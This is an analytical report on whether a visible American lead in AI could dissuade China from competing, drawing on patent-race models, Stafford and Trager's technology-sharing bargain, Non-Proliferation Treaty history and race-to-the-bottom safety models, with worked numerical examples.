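# Can a visible lead in AI deter a rival state, and how fast does the rival copy it?

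## The question and the two answers to it

Dissuasion by a visible lead means trying to keep a rival from competing in a technology by letting it see how far behind it is. In artificial intelligence (AI), the question concerns the United States, whose companies build the most capable models, and China, whose best models reach the same level some months later. An American advance might look so large that Chinese leaders put their money and engineers into something else. It might equally persuade them that the same advance is possible, that China needs it and that there is little time.

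According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, members of the Biden administration came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that human-level AI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at every mental task. If the United States did build AGI first, China would still have to decide how to respond.

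In this report, the leader is the state with the most capable AI systems, and the follower is the state behind it. Both terms include the companies that each government can direct or restrain. The lag is the time the follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader has reached it. If a Chinese model matches in December what an American model did in June, the lag is six months. Disclosure is anything that lets the follower see the leader's capability, such as a product release, a test result, a paper, a demonstration or a leak. Restraint means slowing or stopping one's own development, and it is unilateral when no agreement binds the rival to do the same.

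A follower that sees its rival make a large gain can quit, copy, attack or bargain. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, suggests that China might try to hinder the American effort or launch a matching project. It might strike first if it thought the United States was about to build an AI that would settle the contest for good. Even a state that will probably win may be tempted to strike first to remove the remaining chance of losing. In a bargain, the follower could stand down in return for a licence or a share in the technology.

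Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made a display of this kind in 2026, when it claimed that its Mythos model was edging closer to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own better successors. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported on Chinese developers who were trying to close the gap. They were already trying to do so before Anthropic made its claim, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of their effort the claim caused.

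### The players in 2026

Companies hold most of the capability on both sides. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry, and counts 50 such models from the United States and 30 from China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* identifies OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the American developers with the most resources. A partly different group owns much of the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

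China's main AI developers are the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a few start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. It estimates that Chinese models are still only about six months behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the best public American model in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

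Private ownership makes it harder for a state to deter a rival by displaying its lead in AI. An air force can choose when to unveil a new bomber and how closely it can be photographed, but AI companies decide what to reveal about their models. They release what they can sell and hold back what might help a competitor. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, amount of data or length of training for several of their largest systems. Chinese engineers can therefore see what these models do but must work out how the companies built them. Most Chinese companies, by contrast, publish their best models in open-weight form, which means anyone can run and alter the trained parameters, so American engineers can inspect those models directly.

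The two sides may also have different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy. A company that aims to put cheap AI in factories can still succeed if an American model tops a benchmark.

### Dissuasion and deterrence

The word "deter" covers two mechanisms. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to hurt a rival if it does something, such as a warning that the United States would disable any Chinese data centre above a certain size. Dissuasion, as the term is used here, involves no threat. The rival concludes that it cannot win the race and spends its resources elsewhere, as China might if its engineers despaired of matching an American test result.

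American defence planners drew a similar line in the Quadrennial Defense Review of 2001, a Pentagon strategy document that made dissuasion one of four goals, alongside reassuring allies, deterring threats and defeating aggressors. Kugler's *Dissuasion as a Strategic Concept*, from December 2002, explained that deterrence threatens unacceptable losses to an enemy who already has the means and the intention to attack. Dissuasion is aimed at a country that could become a serious rival but has not yet done so. The United States dissuades such a country by making clear that it will counter every hostile step, so that the effort would gain nothing. Kugler's version still includes military pressure, which he wanted applied "with a velvet glove". *Dissuasion Strategy*, from the Washington defence institute CSBA, found "uncertainty and even confusion" about the difference between the two ideas even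 after the Pentagon had reaffirmed dissuasion in its 2006 review.

Bunn's account in *Force Posture and Dissuasion* (2004) is more useful here because she asked whether a show of strength would discourage a rival or spur it on. Her working definition of dissuasion is discouraging an adversary from developing, deploying, enlarging, improving or transferring threatening military capabilities. Dissuasion therefore aims at capabilities the adversary does not yet have, or has in smaller numbers or lower quality than it might otherwise reach.

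Bunn's example of missile defence shows how the same policy can encourage or discourage a rival's build-up. A small American system aimed at other countries might lead China to build more and better missiles to stay ahead of it. A large enough system might convince China that trying to overcome it was pointless, but Bunn could not say how large it would have to be or whether any size would be enough. She added that when a state refrains, it is hard to know why, since it may have had reasons of its own, a difficulty that affects all evidence on the subject.

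Bunn also doubted that governments would often act to dissuade rivals. Most decisions about military forces have other motives and affect a rival's plans as a by-product. This is even truer of commercial AI than of the Pentagon. She made an exception for research and development short of full production, where a visible ability to invent and build things quickly could itself discourage competitors.

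### The case for showing the lead

*In defense of the arms races that end arms races*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for racing early to prevent a worse race later. The essay grants that arms races usually waste resources and often resemble the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. It gives three arguments that some races are exceptions.

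One argument for racing early is that a state may sensibly start a race it would win now if a worse one is inevitable later. For example, had the United States kept building up its military capacity after the Second World War, it might have had the leverage to stop the Soviet Union from acquiring nuclear weapons. Another argument is that an early race is harder to enter, so fewer states take part, and small groups reach stable arrangements more easily than large ones. The last argument is specific to AI. If developers push hard on algorithms while hardware is still weak, they can make their mistakes before a bad system can do much damage.

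Some of these arguments have held up better than others. The hardware argument assumed that computing power was scarce, but OpenAI alone now has data centres equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek's claim that it trained the model that startled American investors in January 2025 for just $6 million challenges the argument from entry costs. On timing, the principle holds only if the later race is inevitable, and a reader objected that after 1945 most people believed capitalism and communism could coexist. The author conceded that the postwar case could be challenged on several grounds and said that a rewritten essay would focus on the general conditions under which a race can be deterred.

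The author set out those conditions in the discussion under the essay, and they are the best part of the case. A state with clear advantages in talent, resources and industry may not have to race. It can develop the technology far enough to prove what it could do, show "extreme capability in a limited sense", and leave the rest unbuilt. The author calls this a capacity race to deter a deployment race. The leader can stop at any stage of development, provided it keeps its engineers employed and trained so that nobody doubts it could go further. Part of this is deterrence, since the author wants the leader to signal that it could use its advantage for coercion and then not do it.

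However, the display works only if the rival believes the advantage will last. Otherwise, the author wrote, the leader may get "a Sputnik or AlphaGo type event" and galvanise its competitors. Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, spurred the American space programme. AlphaGo was the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

This condition is hard to meet in AI. Computing power comes closest to meeting it, because it is costly, slow to build and impossible to copy from a published paper. Yet an American advantage of about sixteen to one has not persuaded Chinese companies to quit, and they have stayed within months of the frontier.

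### The case against

Gwern Branwen's *'Winning' AI Arms Races* makes the opposing case as a challenge to anyone who wants the United States to race. He first wrote it in November 2024 as a comment on Lovely's article. Lovely had searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence that China was racing toward AGI, but found only a handful of mentions of AGI, in the passages urging the United States to build it.

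Branwen argues that a public American display of AGI would create the race it was meant to win. The argument grants the racers' premise and supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year, or at most two, before China and shows it off in public. Xi Jinping then realises his mistake, declares a national emergency and starts a Chinese programme, and other countries start theirs too. The American success gives them all a feasibility signal, which is information about whether a goal can be reached at all. They also know more and more about how to reach it, can borrow, steal or imitate the first system, and feel they must hurry before it is too late.

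Branwen then asks what the winner would do with its one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese AI programmes with massive hacking, or seek a United Nations ban on rival systems and enforce it with air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could license the technology to China. It could also do nothing and enjoy economic growth of more than 10% until the Chinese systems arrive. Branwen complains that advocates of racing do not say which option they would choose, or why a government would carry it out when easier stopgaps were available. He compares this to the atomic bomb, which gave the United States a temporary monopoly and every other power a reason to end it. Asking the AGI for a plan does not help if the government has already refused to carry out every workable plan.

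*Contain and verify*, an essay by a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, agrees that being first to a powerful system is not enough, unlike in a footrace, where finishing first settles the matter. Mateusz adds a reason why even a large lead might achieve little. Being much stronger than an opponent falls well short of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", which is an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and did not get the governments it wanted. Mateusz does find one racing advocate with something like a plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage and then share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. This partly answers Branwen, though it depends on the advantage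 lasting long enough for the offer to matter.

The weaker part of Branwen's argument is his picture of China. He relied on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had returned from meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, and took him to mean that nobody there was racing, because the Chinese were confident they could catch up a few years after any breakthrough. Larks (2024) reposted the comment in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, and readers there corrected it. Hsu had actually described national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and "stay abreast" of AI. He later confirmed that the Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier.

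This correction weakens both answers. If China was already trying to keep up, an American display could speed up its effort but could not start it. Dissuasion also becomes harder. The LessWrong author suspected that a state can deter others from entering an industry more easily than it can drive them out once they are established, and China's AI industry was established by 2026.

Proof that the Americans will arrive first gives a rival no reason to quit if it plans to come second and benefit anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes such a plan in China, which some observers call "fast follow". The plan begins with catching up in chip production and relies on China's strength in putting technology to use. Branwen, paraphrasing Hsu, compared it to the Chinese carmaker BYD coming after Tesla and taking the market.

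### Four questions

Branwen and the LessWrong author agree on more than their titles suggest, since both expect a display to provoke a rival that thinks it can catch up. They disagree about whether a leader can make its advantage last and what it would do in the meantime. If we break that disagreement into smaller questions, we can bring evidence to bear on it.

1. When does a follower quit? It has to weigh the cost of going on against its chance of winning, and also against what it earns along the way and what second place would bring. Economists have modelled this choice for companies in research races.
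2. What does disclosure teach the follower? A bare announcement may carry only the feasibility signal. A published method or a model open to the public may give away much of the solution, and a leader that wants to impress its rival has to decide how much proof to offer.
3. How long does copying take? The lag sets the time in which the leader must carry out whatever plan it has. Branwen allowed it one or two years, and current estimates of the lag are shorter.
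4. Can one side slow down alone? A leader that fears provoking its rival might prefer to hold back, but Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

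## When a follower gives up

A state that falls behind in AI must decide whether to keep paying for research that may never put it ahead. Economists in the 1980s studied the same decision in companies racing for a patent. The first company to make the invention takes most of the reward, and its rivals get little or nothing for their money. A company that can see early on that it will lose should therefore quit at that point.

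### How a small lead can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked how far ahead a company must be before its rival drops out. In their simplest model, any lead is enough. Two companies work at the same fixed pace, and the chance that a company makes the invention at any moment rises with the time it has spent. Research loses money at first, while success is unlikely, and makes money later. A company working alone can expect a profit from start to finish, but if both work until one wins, both can expect a loss.

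Suppose that company A starts a week before company B. At some point A will have enough experience to expect a profit from then on, even with B still in the race, so A will not leave. B will have a week's less experience and still expect a loss, so it will leave. Both companies can work this out in advance. B knows that it would eventually leave with nothing, so it never enters, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as A's. Fudenberg and colleagues call this "ε-preemption", where ε (epsilon) stands for an arbitrarily small head start.

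Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result for two players racing to a finishing line for a prize that they cannot share. The winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and competition changes its behaviour only in the first stage of the race, if at all. Who wins depends on the players' patience, their efficiency and how much they value the prize, as well as their distance from the line. A state that is slightly behind could therefore still be the favourite if it wanted the prize much more.

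These models are the best theoretical support for dissuasion, because in them a rational competitor gives up without any threat. However, Fudenberg and colleagues' result depends on two assumptions that may not hold in AI: that research is unprofitable when two competitors do it, and that the follower cannot get ahead while the leader keeps working.

### How a chance of leapfrogging keeps a race going

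Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the assumption about getting ahead in a second model, where research has two stages. A company must make a preliminary invention, such as working out the concept behind a product, before it can develop something it can patent. A less experienced company may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival, leapfrogging the leader. The former leader may then be the one that quits.

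In this model, the follower may drop out at the start, stay until a certain date, or stay for good unless the leader completes the first stage early, depending on the costs and the odds. A breakthrough can be worth less to the follower the later it comes. An early one makes the leader drop out, but a leader that has been working for a long time is close to its own breakthrough and will stay in the race.

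Slow information can also keep a follower in the race. In a third model, each company can take one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each company sees what its rival did in earlier periods but not what its rival is doing now. A follower one step behind can sometimes catch up by taking two steps while the leader takes one. The leader knows this and sometimes takes two steps as well, so each has to guess what the other will do. A follower two or more steps behind cannot catch up in a single period, and it drops out. The leader then slows to the cheaper pace of one step per period.

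In this model, a larger prize has no effect on a follower that is two steps behind, but it makes a close race fiercer. As the delay in seeing the rival's work shrinks towards zero, even a one-step lead becomes enough to end the race. A follower that can hide its progress is therefore harder to discourage than one whose progress is visible.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which research is uncertain and rivals respond to each other as the race unfolds. In the model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. A leader that wants its rival to slow down therefore needs a wide lead, and showing a narrow one only confirms to the follower that the race is close.

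### A race between two states

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) adapted these ideas to two states competing in AI. The paper is a preliminary draft, but it models the follower's decision more fully than the patent-race papers do, because it allows for research to bring benefits before the race ends.

In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research brings a discovery with some fixed probability, and each discovery moves the state one step up a ladder of knowledge. The top step is "transformative AI", which here means a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows how high the ladder is. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state had before has a fixed chance of reaching the top. The race ends when a state reaches the top, and in every later period the winner receives a reward and the loser a penalty.

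A state also gains interim benefits from the lower steps it reaches, whether or not it finishes first. The leader keeps the whole benefit of a step until the follower reaches it too, and then the two states split it. A follower therefore gains something by rediscovering what the leader already knows, and the leader loses the same amount.

Finally, research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states equally, whichever of them caused it. Stafford and Trager mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms briefly destroyed over a trillion dollars of wealth. Because a rival's accident would also harm the leader, the leader has a reason to want its rival out of the race even when the leader is sure to win.

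If the states do not make their behaviour depend on what the other did earlier, two kinds of race are possible. In a Limited Race, a state that falls far enough behind drops out for good. In a Perpetual Race, both states keep going until one of them reaches the top, however wide the gap. (If research pays too little even for the leader, neither state does any.)

Whether a wide gap can make the follower give up depends on the interim benefit of each research step. If that benefit is large enough, research is worthwhile even when the chance of winning is close to zero. If it is small, the follower invests mainly for the chance of winning, which shrinks as the gap grows. A wide enough gap can then keep the follower from doing research, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. Their Proposition 1 states that this can happen if and only if the benefit of each step is at or below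 a certain threshold.

The proposition covers both a follower that quits on its own and one that stays out because the leader shares technology with it. Only the first is an example of dissuasion. A leader that fears accidents may prefer to share, even when it is far ahead.

### The chance of catching up

A follower with almost no hope can still have good reason to invest, as the following example shows. This report's author did the calculations, using values from one of Stafford and Trager's illustrations. Each state has a 0.4 chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 0.1 chance of ending the race.

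Let x be the chance that a follower one step behind ever draws level. In any period, one of four things happens:

- The follower makes a discovery and the leader does not. The chance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the follower has drawn level.
- Both make a discovery and the race goes on, or neither does. The chance is 0.144 + 0.36 = 0.504, and the follower is still one step behind.
- The leader alone makes a discovery and the race goes on. The chance is 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216. The follower is now two steps behind and has to make up one step twice, which it does with chance x².
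- The leader makes the discovery that ends the race. The chance is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

This gives the equation x = 0.24 + 0.504x + 0.216x², whose relevant solution is about 0.69. A follower G steps behind has to make up one step G times, so its chance of ever drawing level is about 0.69 to the power G. It must draw level before it can win, and from there the two states have equal chances, so its chance of winning is half its chance of drawing level.

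| Steps behind | Chance of ever drawing level | Chance of winning | Chance of drawing level if the finish is ten times as far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 35% | 88% |
| 2 | 48% | 24% | 78% |
| 5 | 16% | 8% | 54% |
| 10 | 3% | 1% | 29% |

The last column uses a 0.01 chance that a frontier discovery ends the race, so the states expect about a hundred more frontier discoveries instead of ten. A follower ten steps behind then has a 29% chance of drawing level. A lead discourages a rival much more if the rival thinks the race is nearly over, because in a long race the leader has time to run into bad luck.

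The follower that is ten steps behind has a 3% chance of drawing level, but it gains from research even without counting that chance. In Stafford and Trager's illustration, each step is worth 0.9 per period, and both states value a benefit one period away at 95% of what it would be worth today. When the follower rediscovers something the leader knows, it gets half of 0.9, or 0.45, in every period from the next one onwards. That stream is worth 8.55 today. Since research succeeds 40% of the time, a period of research brings in 3.42 on average. Subtracting 1 for the research itself and 0.25 for the accidents it can be expected to cause the follower leaves an average gain of 2.17 per period.

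If each step is worth only 0.2, a period of research brings in 0.76 and costs 1.25, so the follower loses 0.49 per period and needs the final prize to make up the loss. In the illustration, winning is worth 5 more than losing in every later period. But for a follower ten steps behind, the chance of winning is small and the prize is far off, so that chance is worth less than 0.15 today and the follower quits. A follower with no hope of winning would keep going only if each step were worth at least about 0.33.

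### Whether AI pays from second place

It is unclear which side of that line China is on, but AI seems nearer to the Perpetual Race than the bomb was. Stafford and Trager argue that a state that has almost built a nuclear weapon has gained very little, whereas AI research has immediate uses "from defense to grading homework assignments". A model some months behind the best can still write software or inspect parts in a factory. A government also values military and industrial uses that never appear in a company's accounts.

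The main reason for doubt is that China's AI companies have so little revenue compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, and not all of that revenue is profit. The relevant figure is also only the extra value China gets from doing its own research instead of using somebody else's models, which is narrower than the total value of AI to China. If American companies sold their best models cheaply in China, this extra value would fall and quitting would look better. Chinese developers have a stronger reason to continue if the United States keeps those companies out, because they then have the home market to themselves.

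Chinese companies have kept going despite a large disadvantage in computing power, but this doesn't show which kind of race they are in. A follower in a Limited Race also keeps going while the gap is small, and a lag of about six months may be small. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure research gains in the real world, so their model can't be used to convert months into steps. On balance, the wide usefulness of AI makes a Perpetual Race more likely, though nobody has measured the benefit to China, which would determine whether it is above or below the threshold.

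A leader could try to discourage its rival by making the rival's research harder, for instance by withholding chips. In the example, halving the follower's chance of a discovery to 0.2 doubles the dividing line to about 0.66 per step (again the author's arithmetic). That is still below 0.9, so the follower would keep investing but make fewer discoveries. Such restrictions can widen the gap without making the rival quit.

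A public display of the lead shows the follower how far behind it is, which lowers its hopes of winning. But the display also shows how much money and power AI can bring, and this might work against the leader. A follower that had thought each step was worth 0.2 might decide that it is worth 0.9. In Stafford and Trager's model, states know all these values from the start, so a display could not teach them anything. The paper leaves the effect of a feasibility signal to later work.

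### Buying restraint with technology

If a visible lead isn't enough to deter the follower, the leader can offer it something for staying out of the race. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares one older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader withholds only the final breakthrough. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, the deal ends for good and the race begins.

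Both sides can gain from this. The leader is certain to finish first, and the follower receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also rarer, because only one state is experimenting and the technology it hands over has already been tested.

When interim benefits are above the threshold, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A follower very close behind would rather try to win. A leader very far ahead has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In the illustration above, a follower one step behind refuses the deal, and a leader three or more steps ahead refuses to share. Both accept only when the gap is exactly two steps.

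Under Proposition 2, this happens when discoveries come fast enough, each one is unlikely to end the race, the interim benefits lie in a middle range, and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. The last condition is surprising, since high stakes usually make rivals less willing to compromise, but a leader with a lot to lose will share to avoid a race even when it is some way ahead. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in their illustration, they found that, whatever the gap, the follower would give up the final prize but the leader would no longer share.

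This counts against trying to dissuade a rival by building an ever larger lead. If the follower's interim benefits are high, a wider gap will not make it quit, and will remove the leader's reason to bargain. The two states can then end up in a Perpetual Race that they could have avoided when they were closer together.

Ongoing cash payments are hard to sustain, even though they seem simpler, because a follower that stops researching falls further behind every time the leader makes a discovery. Its threat to rejoin the race weakens, so the leader is willing to pay less and less. In a Limited Race, the gap eventually becomes so wide that the leader can stop paying without any risk that the follower will come back. The follower anticipates this and rejoins before it happens, and the leader, anticipating that, stops paying earlier still. Both can follow this reasoning back to the beginning, so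 they never make the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway.

Technology sharing avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant. The follower can always go back to racing from the same distance, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager found that sharing works and cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is a long way off. In other cases, only cash works. They mention that the leader could let the follower use its AI over the internet without explaining how it works. This seems closer to cash than to sharing, since the follower learns little about building AI and the leader can cut off access once the gap is wide enough.

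The bargain does not always need inspectors. In one extension of the model, the follower can do secret research while still receiving technology. For some parameter values, the follower would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, would refuse the deal. But if the final breakthrough is far away, or accidents are likely or damaging, secret research is not worth the money and the deal can hold.

In practice, the follower's ability to copy is a bigger obstacle. In the model, the follower has to discover from scratch anything the leader does not share. If Chinese engineers can already reproduce American advances easily, the United States has less to offer China.

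### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager use the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as their real-world example. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states might increase greatly within a decade. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and states with nuclear technology agreed to help them use it for peaceful purposes.

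The first version of the treaty was much less generous. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other countries objected that this would permanently divide the world into states with the bomb and states without it. In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of these countries capable of building a weapon within ten years. The two superpowers began to revise the draft in the second half of 1967. The United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, after the negotiators added guarantees on civilian technology. Article IV commits the treaty's members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

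This looks like the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers made concessions because several states were close enough to building a bomb to be a threat. Most of the others accepted because they were not close enough to prefer finishing one.

Historians disagree about whether the treaty was such a bargain. Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it also shared technology with states outside the treaty. But he too reports that countries refused to join an unequal system unless they got something in return. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to persuading these countries, whatever the United States intended.

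The results are disputed as well. Some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek the bomb and to get it. One of them also found that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. In response to India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most large suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. American and Soviet protection also gave many allies a reason not to build their own weapons, so technology sharing does not fully explain their restraint.

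AI would be a harder case than nuclear power. A country can run a reactor under inspection without building a bomb, but much of the research that improves a commercial AI model also brings its developer closer to more powerful systems. China would have to give up part of a profitable industry and accept technology that always lags somewhat behind. The American government would have to make private companies give valuable secrets to their competitors. Some states did accept permanent second place in return for technology under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most of them were not great powers.

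### Followers that take more risks

A follower that neither quits nor accepts a bargain may try to catch up by cutting corners on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a related model in which each state can use a new technology at once or wait until it understands the risks. A follower with little chance of winning gives up, but a capable follower close behind a rival it regards as an enemy will accept a greater risk of disaster for both sides in order to win. A lead large enough to worry such a follower but too small to make it quit can therefore be more dangerous than an even race.

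Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or Unsafe development and moved one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had moved further by the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

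Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings from the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, a group the researchers added later.

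The result in the title comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. In their fullest statistical model, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when they left out each player's first choice. In simpler models, the effect was weak and in the opposite direction. Even in the fullest model, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor than the lead, since players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so.

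The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to choose Unsafe, because only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same game with AI language models as players. They point out in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) that a player who finishes behind keeps its earnings from the rounds however much risk it took. A player who is sure to lose should therefore choose Unsafe every time. In a real race, though, a state that loses can still suffer from its own accidents. The language models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind, and some could recite the rules without keeping track of the game, so their choices do little to confirm the human result.

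A more basic limitation of the experiment is that players had no option to stop investing and keep what they had. They could choose only Safe or Unsafe, and anyone who took longer than two minutes over a decision was removed from the game and lost their payment. The experiment can show how people compete when they have to stay in a race, but a test of dissuasion would have to let them leave.

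## What disclosure tells the rival

A lead can discourage a rival only if the rival knows about it, and most ways of making it known give away more than its size. Suppose an American company shows an AI system designing a working computer chip without human help. Chinese engineers and officials could learn several things from the demonstration:

- They can estimate how far behind they are. A wide gap discourages them, while a narrow one gives them a reason to speed up.
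- They find out that an AI system can design a chip at all, which encourages them.
- They may pick up hints about the method, such as how much computing power the system used. Hints save them from trying approaches that do not work, so this encourages them too.
- They have to guess what the company has not shown. If they suspect that it has a better system in the laboratory, the gap looks wider. If they suspect that it picked the one chip its system could manage, the gap looks narrower.

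The leader controls only part of what the rival learns. Companies can keep their methods secret, but showing that a system works also shows the rival that such a system is possible.

### The feasibility signal

The economists Moscarini and Squintani studied research centres that hold different beliefs about how promising a line of research is. Centres with good early results tend to hide them, because the news would draw in competitors and possibly imitators. Pessimistic centres never hear the news, so they give up early or do not start. Moscarini and Squintani count this as a loss to society because it may slow innovation. But a leader that wants the field to itself should welcome its rivals' pessimism, which a public success would end.

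A made-up example shows how the feasibility signal can outweigh the bad news about the gap. Suppose Chinese planners think there is a 20% chance that some goal is reachable, and a 50% chance that they would get there first if it is. They therefore put their overall chance of winning at 10%. The United States then demonstrates a prototype, which shows the planners that the goal is reachable but also that they are behind. They cut their estimate of getting there first to 25%. Since they no longer doubt that the goal is reachable, their overall chance is also 25%, up from 10%.

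Had the planners been 90% sure from the start that the goal could be reached, the same demonstration would have cut their chance from 45% to 25%. A display therefore discourages a rival most when nobody doubted that the goal was reachable. An AI system that builds its own successor would impress Beijing far more than a slightly better score on an old benchmark, but only the benchmark score meets that condition.

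### When both sides know the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines only how competitors' knowledge of each other's capability affects the risk of an accident. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

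*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) assumes that a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and that a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. An enmity of 0.4 means the team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 0.9, and both know that the leader's capability is 0.09 higher. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could overtake it with a safety just under 0.41. Winning would then be worth about 0.41 to the follower, compared with 0.05 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. The follower would have to go down to 0.01 to beat that, and winning would then be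 worth no more to it than losing, so the leader wins.

In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.9 ahead can therefore be completely safe and still win if the enmity is 0.9 or less.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case of public information with two others. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under no information, a team does not know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position because they did not know how hard the problem was. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams whose capabilities can be anywhere between 0 and a maximum.

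| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

No information is safest in both rows. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. With public information, any two teams that are close together take large risks, even if both are strong, so public information is the most dangerous condition in the first row. In the second row, where enmity and capability are both low, public information is safer than private. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception under the heading "The curse of too much information", although in their abstract they write simply that danger increases with what teams know.

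### Adding luck to the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They model two states, and they measure how much a lead in performance matters with a number m, which they call decisiveness. "Performance" here is capability minus safety, as before. A state that leads by k in performance wins with probability

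1 / (1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader is certain to win, and the model becomes the one above.

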